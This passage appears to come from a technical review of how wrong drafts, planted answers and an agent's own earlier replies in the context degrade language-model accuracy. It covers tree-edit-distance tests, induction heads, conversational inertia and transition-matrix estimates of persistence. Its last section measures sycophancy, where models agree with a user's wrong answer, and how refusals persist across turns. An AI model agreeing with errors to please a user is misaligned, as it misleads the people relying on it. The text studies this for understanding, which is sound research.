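A draft could lower accuracy merely by distracting the model, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show whether new solutions resemble the draft. To test for resemblance, Cheng and colleagues used Game of 24, in which the player must combine four whole numbers from 1 to 13, using each once, into an expression equal to 24. Any such expression can be drawn as a tree with the numbers at the tips and an operation at each fork.

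The tree edit distance between two expressions is the smallest number of changes that turns one tree into the other, where a change inserts a node, deletes a node or relabels one. Suppose the numbers are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the wrong draft is $(1+2\times 3)\times 4$, which equals 28. Here are two correct solutions:

- $(1+(2+3))\times 4$ has a distance of 1 from the draft. Relabelling the inner multiplication as an addition is enough.
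- $(1+3)\times(2+4)$ has a distance of 4. Deleting the 2 and the inner multiplication leaves $(1+3)\times 4$, and inserting an addition above the 4 and a new 2 beside it completes the tree.

The distance measures how much of the draft's structure remains in the new answer. It doesn't measure accuracy, since both answers are equally correct.

Cheng and colleagues compared each draft with answers the model wrote after seeing it and with answers the same model wrote without it. They needed the second set because models often arrive at similar expressions independently. The answers written after seeing the draft were closer to it on average in every model tested. They remained closer when the prompt no longer invited the model to reuse sound ideas. Distraction or a longer prompt might make answers worse but would not make them resemble a particular draft.

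Cheng and colleagues conclude that models follow the draft's faulty line of reasoning and do more than imitate its surface, but the study shows only a resemblance that either copying or shared reasoning could produce. A short arithmetic expression and its tree are almost the same thing, so a model that copied the draft's text and changed one symbol would also get a distance of 1. The distance covers only the final expression, not the reasoning before it, and the study includes no measurements inside the network.

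### Saying that the draft is wrong

Perhaps the models simply fail to notice the error. Cheng and colleagues tested this in two ways. In one test the prompt stated several times, in capitals, that the draft's answer was incorrect and that the model must not copy it. In the other they went back to the original runs and kept only the replies in which the model itself had given the verdict "Incorrect". On AIME 2024, the scores with one wrong draft were:

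| Model | No draft | Draft to check | Prompt says it is wrong | Model says it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 28.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3 | 43.8 | 25.0 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 41.3 | 48.8 | 49.0 |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8 | 67.5 | 76.9 | 93.3 |

Here, a warning in the prompt had no effect on GPT-OSS-20B and made GPT-OSS-120B considerably worse. It helped the other two models but didn't restore their original scores. On GPQA, it removed most of the loss for Qwen3-32B, which scored 57.6% without a draft, 34.2% with a draft but no warning, and 54.9% with both.

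On MMLU-Redux, several models did better with a wrong draft labelled as wrong than with no draft. Cheng and colleagues point out that this benchmark depends more on knowledge than on reasoning. A simpler possible explanation is that the questions are multiple choice, so a reliable label rules out one option. The label gives the same hint on GPQA, so the wrong draft may still be doing some harm there even if the score is close to the original.

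The last column keeps only replies in which the model found the error in the draft. This favours high scores, because a model that finds the error is more likely to be able to solve the problem anyway. Nemotron-32B's 93.3% is therefore weak evidence that a wrong draft can help. GPT-OSS-20B's low score is much stronger evidence that a wrong draft can hurt, because it fell 23 points short even though the selection favoured it. Resemblance to the draft can also increase without accuracy falling. On Game of 24, GPT-OSS-20B lost no accuracy in the replies where it had rejected the draft, although rejected drafts generally still made the new expressions more similar to the old ones.

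A bare label helps so little partly because it carries little information. *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, a theoretical paper from 2026, points out that finding the first wrong step in a solution rules out more than rejecting the complete solution does, because it excludes every solution that begins the same way. If a solution has ten steps with three options each, there are 59,049 possible solutions. Learning that one of them is wrong rules out only that one, while learning that its first step is wrong rules out a third of them.

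A label also has to compete with the wording of the thing it labels. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured this in small models that issue commands to software tools. He compared the log-probability of a failed command before the attempt with its log-probability after the command and its error message had entered the context. In a third version, the software merely acknowledged the command without reporting success or failure. The total change then splits into two parts:

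$$\Delta_{\text{total}} = \Delta_{\text{wording}} + \Delta_{\text{label}}.$$

The wording term is the change in the log-probability of a repeat when the context goes from containing no attempt to containing the wrong attempt and a neutral acknowledgement. The label term is the further change when an error message replaces the acknowledgement. For SmolLM2-1.7B, the wording term was 11.7 nats and the label term was 2.2 nats, so the error message made a repeat more likely. In a program-repair task, error messages made a repeat less likely, but by far less than the wording made it more likely. Across the experiments, the wording accounted for 83% of the effect.

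Some of this is ordinary copying that raises the probability of any similar command. The correct command, which usually shares most of its tokens with the failed one, also became more likely, by 4.3 nats on average, but the failed command gained much more. Telling the models not to repeat failed commands did not reduce the effect. Gumaan tested only models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The larger models within each family copied less, but we can't tell from his data whether the label would outweigh the copying in a model a hundred times the size.

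Failed attempts kept in the conversation don't always make later ones worse, and can help when an external program has tested each one. *A-ProS* (2026) tested models on programming-contest problems, with an external judge running each program. GPT-5 and DeepSeek, working together, solved 19 of 47 problems (40.4%) when they kept the conversation history across attempts, and 14 (29.8%) when each attempt started without it. That difference is not statistically significant, but repeated failures of the same kind were about a third as common with the history.

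### One wrong answer, repeated

Nam and colleagues, whose planted replies to multiple-choice questions came up earlier, also compared errors from the assistant with errors from the user. In the user's version, the question ends with "I think the correct answer is" and a wrong answer. On 43 problems about shapes in space, both kinds did serious damage, but neither was always worse:

| Model | No error | Two wrong replies by the assistant | One wrong suggestion by the user |
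|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 16.6 | 17.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6 | 79.3 | 68.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9 | 38.1 | 41.3 |

In three small open-weight models, one wrong suggestion by the user lowered average accuracy more than one wrong reply by the assistant. For Qwen2.5-3B, it lowered accuracy more than five wrong replies did. The comparison changes both the speaker and the wording, since the user expresses an opinion and the assistant gives an answer. Still, it shows that a model can follow an error that isn't presented as its own.

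The effect also differed greatly between question sets, which the averages don't show. Qwen3-4B scored 97.0% on ARC, a set of school science questions, and 95.2% after the assistant had given the same wrong answer five times. On the graduate-level questions in GPQA, its accuracy fell from 40.9% to 22.2% after one wrong reply and to 15.2% after five. Repeating an error has little effect when the model strongly favours its own answer. This fits the arithmetic of the Rome example, in which an earlier answer has to overcome the model's initial preference. Within one set, though, accuracy on a question without errors in the context often did not predict accuracy after errors well.

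Copying explains most of the new mistakes after several wrong replies, but the effect of a single suggestion from the user varied a lot between models. On GPQA, 89% of Qwen2.5-3B's wrong answers matched the user's suggestion, but only 35% of Gemma-2-2B's did, which is hardly more than chance. After five wrong replies by the assistant, 94% of Gemma-2-2B's wrong answers matched the planted one.

Nam and colleagues also measured how much a model's answers vary when it answers the same question 50 times. They used entropy,

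$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of answers that choose option $i$. With four options, $H$ is 2 bits if all are equally common and 0 if the model always chooses the same one. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.58 bits without planted answers and 0.09 after two wrong replies. For a single question, that is roughly the difference between an 86–14 split between two options and a 99–1 split.

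Correct replies had nearly the same effect, bringing the same model down to 0.07 bits. Agreement between samples is therefore a poor sign of correctness once the context contains an answer, and asking again in the same conversation produces little new. This may partly explain why five attempts did not rescue GPT-OSS-20B in the draft experiments.

### Cleaning the draft or training the model

If a warning is not enough, software can alter the draft before the model uses it. Cheng and colleagues tried asking the model to revise the draft. They also tried a longer procedure, filtering, in which the model writes a general plan without seeing the draft and then keeps only the draft's steps that are correct and fit the plan. Filtering was more reliable. On GPQA, Qwen3-32B scored 58.4% with the filtered draft, about the same as without a draft, and 27.0% with the revised one. On CRUXEval-I, however,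 the model still scored 13 points lower with the filtered draft than without a draft.

These procedures need at least twice as much computation as a single attempt. If filtering only restores the score the model had without a draft, discarding the draft achieves the same score with less computation. Filtering is worthwhile when the draft contains something the model would not easily find again. This may be the case for Nemotron-32B on HMMT 2025, where it scored 92.0% after filtering and 80.4% without a draft.

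Replacing a failed attempt with a description of it keeps some of the information and removes the wording. In Gumaan's experiments, this eliminated 76% of the increase in the log-probability of a repeat. Deleting the attempt restored the context that had produced the failure, so under greedy decoding the model failed in the same way again, which Gumaan had not expected. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) offers some support for using descriptions. Its research agents improved on their best result in 12.0% of later attempts when they saw short digests of earlier attempts, and in 10.2% when they saw recent attempts in full. However, the digests covered about 42 attempts instead of six, so the gain may come from the wider coverage.

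Cheng and colleagues instead changed the model, fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B on 80,000 examples, half with correct drafts and half with wrong ones. For a wrong draft, the example contained a check that found the error, followed by a solution the model had written without a draft. This was meant to teach the model to start afresh after such a check. If the draft was correct, the example reused the draft's answer.

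With one wrong draft, accuracy rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on AIME 2024, but only from 18.8% to 20.7% on AIME 2025. With a correct draft, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 73.1% to 50.6%, almost exactly the original model's score without a draft. The training seems to have made the model disregard drafts in general, even though half of the examples taught it to reuse good ones. Reinforcement learning on the same problems, rewarding only correct final answers, raised accuracy after a wrong draft by just 2 to 5 points.

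Nam and colleagues had more success with reinforcement learning when they planted errors in the training prompts, as their results for Qwen2.5-3B showed, but the gains depended on the training questions. Qwen3-4B, trained on ARC, scored 17.7% on GPQA after three wrong replies, compared with 17.2% before training and 40.9% without any errors. This is probably because planted errors had hardly lowered its accuracy on ARC before training, so the training offered little reward for resisting them.

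The results for Gemma-2-2B suggest that training can also teach a shortcut. After training with planted errors, it scored 33.8% on GPQA following three wrong replies, but only 14.1% with no earlier replies. The planted answers were always wrong, so a model could learn to avoid any answer it had already seen, and guessing among the other three options gives 33%. Testing this would require showing the trained models correct earlier answers, as Cheng and colleagues did with theirs.

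*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) applies a similar idea within a single solution. The model practises by continuing from the opening of a wrong solution, which reportedly improves its recovery from early mistakes. Correct openings have no special role in this training, so it is unclear here too how the training affects the model's use of correct context.

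### Why thinking helped in the running sum

These results appear to contradict Sinha and colleagues, who found that planted errors no longer affected Qwen3 models once thinking was on. All the models in the draft experiments reason before they answer, and some are Qwen3 models in thinking mode. Removing old reasoning can't explain the difference, because neither experiment left any thinking from earlier attempts in the context. Reinforcement learning for reasoning evidently doesn't protect a model from every kind of error in its context.

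In the running-sum task, the old total is only the starting point for the next step, whereas a draft addresses the same question the model is about to answer. The draft's conclusion is therefore a candidate for the new answer, and the prompt includes an instruction to study the draft.

The two settings are also scored differently. The turn score in the running sum ignores inherited errors, but a model that adopts a wrong result from a draft is marked wrong. Thinking models could therefore rely on earlier errors in both settings and lose accuracy only with the drafts.

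Qwen3-32B lost over 20 points on AIME 2024 with or without the instruction to check the draft, so the instruction is not the main cause for this model. Even without it, the prompt presented the draft as something to correct or adopt. Nam and colleagues did not ask the model to examine anything. The wrong answers in their experiments were ordinary assistant replies to the same question, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still lost 27 points on the spatial problems with thinking on. Its thinking was limited to 2,048 tokens, so a higher limit might have helped.

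This supports the view that the repeated question matters, but difficulty could also explain the result. Adding a two-digit number is easy for a thinking model, while strong models often get the selected AIME problems wrong. Misleading material can harm reasoning on hard questions even when it isn't an earlier attempt. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 38 models a graduate economics exam and found that the type of reasoning a model used did not change how much a red herring lowered its accuracy.

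None of these experiments varies only the relation between the old answer and the new question. A direct test would give Qwen3-32B, with thinking on, an AIME problem after a wrong solution either to that problem or to a different one of similar length and difficulty. Each solution would be tested in the user's message and, separately, as an earlier assistant reply. If only wrong solutions to the same problem did harm, the repeated question would explain the conflict. If wrong solutions to different problems were equally harmful, the likelier explanation would be that the running-sum task is too easy for a thinking model to show the effect.

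## Attention to matching positions in earlier replies

The draft experiments measured how closely a new answer resembles an old one, but they did not examine what inside the network produces the resemblance. The best-understood candidate is the induction head, the type of copying head mentioned earlier. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe it as one of two heads in different layers that together form a circuit.

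Suppose that a user asks for the capital of France and the model wrongly replies "The capital is Rome". Several turns later the user asks again, and the model has just written "The capital is" for the second time. The circuit works like this:

1. While the model processed the first reply, a head in an early layer attended from "Rome" to the token just before it. This added to the hidden state at "Rome" the information that the preceding token was "is".
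2. At the second "is", the induction head, which sits in a later layer, computes a query that matches the keys of tokens preceded by "is". One of those tokens is "Rome".
3. The induction head takes up the value at "Rome", which raises the score of "Rome" as the next token.

If the user had asked for the capital of Spain the second time, the circuit would still have favoured "Rome".

Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by giving a model a sequence of random tokens twice. A head qualifies if, during the repeat, it attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and makes the model more likely to predict that token. When they removed these heads from small models, the models benefited much less from earlier context. For large models, their evidence was only correlational.

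### Heads that copy wrong labels

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) looked for similar heads that might cause models to copy mistakes. They gave 11 language models a single prompt containing up to 40 labelled examples and then a new item to label. In one version, every label was wrong and followed a fixed rule, so every vegetable might be labelled "sport". With 40 examples, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, was 28 percentage points less accurate with wrong labels than with correct ones. It also chose the rule's label more often as the number of examples grew, so its errors were not simply random.

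To see where in the network this happened, Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens. This method applies the model's output matrix to the hidden state after an intermediate layer, as if the network ended there. On nearly all the datasets, GPT-J's accuracy with correct and with wrong labels was similar up to layer 13 and diverged after that. With wrong labels it then declined, so the model did better without its later layers. These are GPT-J's accuracies, in percent, averaged over 14 datasets:

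| Removed after layer 16 | Wrong labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.4 | 65.5 |
| Attention | 47.6 | 64.5 |
| MLPs | 38.0 | 65.8 |
| Both | 47.7 | 64.0 |

Nearly all of the recoverable loss in GPT-J came from late attention. But in the larger GPT-NeoX, removing late attention barely changed accuracy with wrong labels (45.2% before and 44.4% after).

Halawi and colleagues then scored each head by how strongly it attended to the labels of examples from the same class as the new item. With $m$ possible labels, and $\alpha_i$ for the attention that the new item pays to the label of example $i$, the score is

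$$\mathrm{PM}=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{same class}}\alpha_i-\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{other classes}}\alpha_i .$$

If there are three labels, and a head puts 0.6 of its attention on labels from the same class and 0.2 on the others, it scores $0.6-0.2/2=0.5$. Halawi and colleagues set the output of GPT-J's five highest-scoring heads, about 1% of all its heads, to zero. The accuracy gap between correct and wrong labels shrank by an average of 38.9%, while accuracy with correct labels fell by about one point. Removing five random heads made little difference. The five heads were chosen on a toy dataset but also mattered on real ones, so their effect is unlikely to be a product of the selection. When only half of the labels were wrong, removing these heads narrowed the gap by just 15% on average and widened it on some datasets.

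These "false induction heads" also directly favoured the wrong label over the correct one, by an average of 6.5 in vocabulary scores, compared with about zero for random heads. This figure is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size, because Halawi and colleagues normalized each head's output on its own, which enlarges a small contribution to the scale of a complete hidden state.

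### Other heads that carry a pattern

Removing GPT-J's five heads left most of the gap in place. Later studies suggest that copying heads are only part of the mechanism, but those studies used other models and did not retest these five heads.

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave Gemma-2 9B sums whose answers were all one too high, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5. After 16 examples, the model continued the pattern in 86% of tests, answering 7 for 3+3. Ye and colleagues then replaced the outputs of six heads with those from the same heads in a run with correct sums. The model returned to ordinary addition every time, while replacing six random heads had little effect. The six heads evidently carry a rule, "add one", which the model can apply to sums that aren't in the prompt. The model could therefore repeat a consistent mistake on new questions without copying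 any earlier answer.

Researchers can also misjudge a head's function from its attention pattern. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples demonstrate. Heads that score high on one property tend to score fairly high on the other. When they removed induction heads but kept the top 2% of function vector heads, models with more than a billion parameters lost hardly more accuracy than when they removed random heads. Some of the heads that Halawi and colleagues found might therefore encode the wrong labelling rule instead of copying a label.

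*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) shows that the result of intervening on attention heads can depend on the method. When eight examples all had the same label, small models gave that label almost regardless of the new item. In Pythia-1B, inserting the outputs of four heads from a run with balanced labels restored 87.6% of the probability that the correct label had lost. Yet zeroing the heads that most directly favoured the wrong label didn't reduce the effect, so the model could still make the error without them. Zeroing them also lowered accuracy when the labels were balanced.

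In other settings, the important heads are not induction heads. *Solution or Skeleton?* (2026) reports that in three code models, a head's induction score was almost unrelated to how much influence it carried from a neighbouring piece of code. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that none of the 20 heads that carried a user's stated opinion in Mistral-7B-Instruct met both criteria for an induction head.

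### Agents that imitate themselves

In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied the influence of a model's own earlier replies rather than examples in a prompt. They tested agents in eight text environments, including mazes, household chores, online shopping and puzzles. In each turn, the agent receives an observation as a user message and replies with a thought and an action. Wan and colleagues argue that agents treat their own earlier replies as examples to imitate, even when those replies achieved nothing, and call this conversational inertia.

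Their evidence from inside the network is a pattern they call diagonal attention. When a model writes the $i$-th token of a new reply, it attends strongly to tokens near the $i$-th position of its earlier replies. On a plot with the tokens of the new reply along one axis and those of an old reply along the other, this produces a diagonal line. For a new reply of $n$ tokens, the measure can be written as

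$$D=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\sum_{k}\;\sum_{|j-i|\le 5}\bar\alpha_{i,(k,j)},$$

where $\bar\alpha_{i,(k,j)}$ is the attention from token $i$ to the $j$-th token of earlier reply $k$, averaged over all heads in the last layer. For the twelfth token, the measure adds up the attention to tokens 7 to 17 of every earlier reply.

Induction heads would produce such a diagonal if the replies followed a fixed format, because the token that followed the same text in an earlier reply would be at nearly the same position. But induction heads match content, not position, so if a new reply opened with ten extra tokens and then repeated an old one, an induction head would attend ten positions off the diagonal, outside the band that Wan and colleagues count. A head that attends to matching positions also need not copy the tokens it finds there.

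As a conversation grew longer, attention to the agent's earlier replies rose steadily, attention to user messages stayed about the same, and attention to the system prompt, which contains the task instructions, fell. Wan and colleagues take this as evidence that the problem is imitation and not length alone. The contrast between replies and user messages is informative because each turn adds one of each. However, these results describe total attention to all earlier replies. If the number of replies grows tenfold while their share of attention only doubles, each reply receives a fifth as much attention on average.

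### Shorter histories

If earlier replies invite imitation, removing some of them should help. Wan and colleagues compared the full history with a sliding window of the last six turns and with periodic clearing. In periodic clearing, the history grows until it reaches 12 turns, and the software then deletes all but the latest one. They also tried adding a written summary at each clearing. These are the average scores over the eight environments, out of 100:

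| History | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 54.4 | 48.3 | 64.6 |
| Last six turns | 64.9 | 58.6 | 66.0 |
| Periodic clearing | 68.9 | 59.2 | 71.1 |
| Clearing with summaries | 68.8 | 57.9 | 67.5 |

The maze accounts for much of the difference. Qwen3-8B scored 39 on it with the full history, 74 with the window and 83 with clearing. Without the maze, its averages would be 56.6, 63.6 and 66.9. A long history can also help. GPT-4o-mini scored almost ten points higher on household tasks with the full history than with the window.

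Comparing periodic clearing with the window is more informative than comparing it with the full history, because clearing and the window both keep about six turns on average. Clearing's four-point advantage for Qwen3-8B therefore can't come from a shorter average history. Wan and colleagues attribute the advantage to the moments just after a clearing, when the agent sees almost none of its old replies and can break out of a loop. In one household task, an agent repeated "exit" until the software cleared its history.

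Another maze experiment supports this explanation. Wan and colleagues started the agent from the same position with one of two planted histories, either four sensible moves or the useless sequence right, left, right, left. After the useless moves, the agent scored 3.1 with the six-turn window and 32.8 with periodic clearing. The planted moves soon dropped out of the window, but by then the agent had filled it with poor moves of its own. Because the starting position was the same for both histories, the difference in later behaviour is good evidence that the effects of earlier actions carry over, but it doesn't show that the attention pattern is the cause.

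Clearing also removes some information that agents need. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, keeping six turns at each clearing gave a score of 29.3, while keeping none gave 25.0.

### Training on long and short histories

Wan and colleagues also trained models to resist this imitation. At each step, they had the model choose one action with the full history and another with only the recent turns. If the two differed, they trained the model to prefer the action chosen with the shorter history. They assumed that this action was less imitative on average, and did not use the environment to judge which action was better.

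For the training itself they used direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of a preferred output relative to a rejected one while comparing both with the original model. If $C$ is the short history, $a_s$ the action chosen with it and $a_l$ the action chosen with the long one, the loss for one pair is

$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(a_s\mid C)}{\pi_0(a_s\mid C)}-\ln\frac{\pi(a_l\mid C)}{\pi_0(a_l\mid C)}\right]\right).$$

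Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the original model, and $\beta$ is a constant that sets the strength of the preference. Both actions are scored with the short history, so the model is never trained to ignore a long one. Wan and colleagues used 8,000 pairs and adjusted 0.4% of the parameters.

Qwen3-8B's average rose from 68.9 to 72.5 with periodic clearing, from 64.9 to 67.4 with the window, and from 54.4 to 59.0 with the full history. Llama-3.1-8B hardly changed, gaining 0.6 points with clearing and losing 0.4 with the full history. Wan and colleagues suggest that Llama had less inertia to remove. In a crafting game, Llama repeated its last action in 6% of steps, while Qwen3-8B did so in 28%.

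In Qwen3-8B, diagonal attention (attention to matching positions in earlier replies) fell by 11% with the window or clearing and by 14.5% with the full history. It fell by about 10% more than attention to earlier replies in general. Because the training pairs contain no information about positions, Wan and colleagues see this larger drop as a sign that the model learned to avoid a harmful pattern rather than to attend less to all earlier text.

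### From attention to cause

Wan and colleagues say they have not established a causal link between diagonal attention and poor performance, and there are several reasons to agree with them.

One is that the measure has no baseline for chance. Diagonal attention made up 2.05% of all attention in Qwen3-8B, and attention to earlier replies as a whole made up 9.01%, so a little under a quarter of the attention to earlier replies was near a matching position. Whether that is a lot depends on the length of the replies. If an old and a new reply both have $n$ tokens, and attention spreads evenly over the old one, the share within five positions of the diagonal is

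$$\frac{11n-30}{n^2}.$$

Evenly spread attention would give a share of 33% for replies of 30 tokens, 23% for 45 tokens and 11% for 100 tokens. The share found in Qwen3-8B is therefore what evenly spread attention would give if replies were about 45 tokens long. The published attention maps show diagonals, so attention is concentrated in those examples, but the average doesn't show how strong the concentration is in general.

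Averaging over heads also hides differences between them. In a layer with 32 heads, an average of 2% could mean that every head puts 2% of its attention near the diagonal, or that one head puts 64% there and the others none. Only the second case would look like a specialized copying mechanism.

The choice of the last layer is another weakness, although Wan and colleagues report a similar trend in other layers. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) describes patching experiments on Qwen3-8B agents in which states from the history had much of their effect on the next action in the middle layers. At the last layer, changing a state affected only the prediction at that same position, which is unavoidable if the change comes after the last attention step. The model may already have moved the relevant information elsewhere by the time the last layer attends to an old reply.

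Even a precise measure of attention would not measure its effect on the output. A head can attend strongly to a token whose value vector adds almost nothing to the output, or it can use information from an earlier token to make repetition less likely.

It is also unclear whether diagonal attention causes repetition or results from it. When a model repeats itself, matching positions contain matching tokens, and this alone could increase diagonal attention. If Wan and colleagues measured each model on its own replies, the trained model may have had less diagonal attention because it repeated itself less. Running both models on identical text would rule this out. The same problem affects *Circular Reasoning* (2026), which reports that attention to recent tokens rises as a reasoning model gets stuck in a loop, and proposes that this attention keeps the loop going.

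The size of the fall in attention also doesn't match the size of the improvement. Periodic clearing lowered diagonal attention by 7%, less than the training did, yet Qwen3-8B scored 4 points higher with it than with the window and 14.5 points higher than with the full history. But clearing, like the shortened histories in the running sum, changes more than the number of old errors. It also deletes observations and makes the instructions a larger share of the remaining context. A cleaner comparison would keep every observation and replace only the agent's replies with neutral text.

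*DeLoop* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to prefer the actions it had used to escape from its own loops. The share of loops in a set of coding environments fell from 57.3% to 6.1%. This drop doesn't show whether the length of the history affects repetition, since training on preferences can reduce repetition without comparing long and short histories.

### Blocking attention in particular heads

A stronger test would be to find the heads in Qwen3-8B with the most diagonal attention and block their attention to matching positions, leaving the text of the conversation unchanged. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) used a similar method. Besides removing whole induction heads, it tried blocking only their characteristic attention pattern, so that the heads can still perform other functions. The test would then compare the log-probability of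 repeating the last action with that of taking a better one.

Such tests are easy to get wrong. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found that a common method of removing heads from GPT-2 small acts after the layer has combined their outputs. None of the five heads that seemed most important under this method were in the correct method's top five. With the correct method, removing one of the top five heads lowered the log-probability of a correct copy by 0.41 nats on average in new examples, compared with 0.03 for random heads. But a larger run gave no clear evidence that these heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic. A test on agents would likewise need a second task to show that the heads do more than support the model's general performance.

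A test would also have to block heads in groups, not just one at a time. In two of the three models in *Solution or Skeleton?*, changing a group of heads at once had about 1.4 and 1.5 times the summed effect of changing each one separately. Liu's results suggest also replacing heads' outputs with those from a run with a different history, in case other heads compensate when some are removed.

The most useful control would block an equal amount of attention to other positions in the same earlier replies. If only blocking the matching positions reduced repeats, that would support Wan and colleagues' account. If both kinds of blocking reduced repeats equally, repetition would depend on attention to the earlier replies, but not on whether the positions match. If neither reduced repeats, diagonal attention in those heads would probably be a by-product of repetitive text.

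## Refusal, sycophancy and hallucination as states that persist

Agents in a loop repeat particular actions. A model can also repeat a type of reply without repeating its content, for example by refusing one request after another or by agreeing with a user's mistakes on several different subjects. Simhi and colleagues measured this for refusal, sycophancy and hallucination. Sycophancy means going along with the user at the expense of the truth. They use hallucination broadly, to mean any wrong answer, plausible or not.

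They found a strong association between neighbouring replies, especially for refusal. Sinha and colleagues chose which earlier totals were wrong, but here the models generated their own earlier replies. Whatever led to one refusal may also have led to the next, so it is harder to tell how much of the association is carry-over.

### Building and labelling the conversations

Simhi and colleagues used two datasets for each behaviour. For hallucination they used TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which contain factual questions with short answers. For refusal they used SORRY-Bench and Do-Not-Answer, which contain requests that a cautious model should decline. For sycophancy they adapted questions from an existing test into two versions, S-neg and S-pos, in which the user proposes an answer. In S-neg, the user claims expertise and proposes a wrong answer, and a sycophantic model agrees. In S-pos,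 the user proposes the right answer but apologizes for usually being wrong, and a sycophantic model goes along with the self-doubt instead of confirming the answer.

The three open-weight models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B with thinking on, and GPT-OSS-20B, all with greedy decoding. Each model had 100 conversations of 20 turns on each dataset. The user's questions were fixed in advance, so they did not depend on the model's replies.

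To make the conversations coherent, Simhi and colleagues put similar questions next to each other. They used an embedding model to turn each question, together with its answer, into a vector. They then ordered the questions by starting from a random one and repeatedly moving to the nearest unused one. Each conversation was a run of consecutive questions from this list.

The first turn of each conversation was a demonstration with a prescribed reply. The reply was a correct short answer for the factual questions, "This is true" or "This is not true" for S-pos and S-neg, and "I refuse to answer that question" for every refusal conversation. In those conversations, the models therefore had a refusal in their history from the start.

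A program then labelled each reply by matching text. An answer to a factual question counted as correct if it contained the reference answer or was part of it. A reply counted as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list that includes "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "decline", but also "don't" and "do not", which are common in ordinary advice. The list of confirming phrases for S-pos contains "that is true" but not "this is true", so unless the code makes an exception, a model that copied the demonstration word for word would count as sycophantic.

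Simhi and colleagues checked 900 replies by hand and found that 6.5% of the labels were wrong on average. Some errors came from wording. For example, one model named the three members of the Triple Entente correctly but in a different form from the reference. Random errors make persistence look weaker than it is. If 6.5% of labels were flipped at random, a true trace of 1.57 would be measured as about 1.4. But errors that depend on the topic can make replies look persistent when they are not. If a model answered several medical questions in a row and included "do not" in each answer, the program would record a series of refusals.

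Phrase matching did much worse in an earlier comparison. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the dataset, compared automatic labels with human ones using Cohen's kappa, which is 0% for chance agreement and 100% for perfect agreement. Keyword matching reached 37.3%, and a small language model trained for the task reached 81%. This doesn't contradict the 6.5%, because the paper used a different keyword list and half of its test replies answered reworded or encoded requests, which are harder to label. But it suggests that the refusal labels deserve more caution than the average implies.

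### From labels to a transition matrix

After labelling, each turn in a conversation is in one of two states, with the behaviour either present or absent. Suppose eight turns go R, R, R, A, A, A, R, R, where R is a refusal and A is an answer. Four refusals are followed by another turn, and three of those next turns are also refusals. Three answers are followed by another turn, and two of those next turns are also answers. The estimated probability of staying in the same state is therefore 3/4 for refusing and 2/3 for answering.

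Let $a$ be the probability that the behaviour stays present and $b$ the probability that it stays absent. The transition matrix lists all four possibilities:

$$T=\begin{pmatrix} a & 1-a\\ 1-b & b\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first row applies when the behaviour is present in the current turn, and the second when it is absent. The first column gives the probability that it is present in the next turn. If the next state does not depend on the current one, both rows are the same, so $a=1-b$ and the trace of the matrix, $a+b$, is 1. States tend to persist when the trace is above 1 and to alternate when it is below 1. In the example with eight turns, the trace is about 1.42.

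The trace also determines how fast the influence of a starting state fades. The eigenvalues of $T$ are the solutions of

$$(a-\lambda)(b-\lambda)-(1-a)(1-b)=(\lambda-1)\big(\lambda-(a+b-1)\big)=0 .$$

One eigenvalue is always 1, and the other is $\lambda_2=a+b-1$, so the trace equals $1+\lambda_2$. The second eigenvalue can be written as $a-(1-b)$, which is the probability of the behaviour after a turn that shows it minus the probability after a turn that does not.

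If $x_t$ is the probability that the behaviour is present at turn $t$, then

$$x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+(1-b)(1-x_t)=(1-b)+\lambda_2 x_t .$$

Each turn therefore multiplies the difference between two conversations that started in different states by $\lambda_2$, leaving $\lambda_2^{\,n}$ of the original difference after $n$ turns.

On SORRY-Bench, the averages over the three models were $a=0.90$ and $b=0.67$. The next reply was a refusal 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after an answer. The difference of 57 percentage points is $\lambda_2$. For these two starting states, the formula gives refusal probabilities of 84% and 52% after two turns, and 78% and 72% after five. The influence of the starting state after five turns is down to $0.57^5$, or about 6% of its initial size. For hallucination, with $\lambda_2$ around 0.12, that influence is down to between 1% and 2% after two turns.

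These later figures are extrapolations. They assume a first-order Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one.

### The traces

The probabilities and traces for the open models are averages over all three. The last two columns give the traces for two closed models from 2025.

| Behaviour and dataset | Stays present | Stays absent | Trace, open models | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
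|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 0.90 | 0.67 | 1.57 | – | – |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 0.89 | 0.70 | 1.59 | – | – |
| Sycophancy, S-pos | 0.55 | 0.77 | 1.33 | 1.23 | 1.40 |
| Sycophancy, S-neg | 0.25 | 0.89 | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
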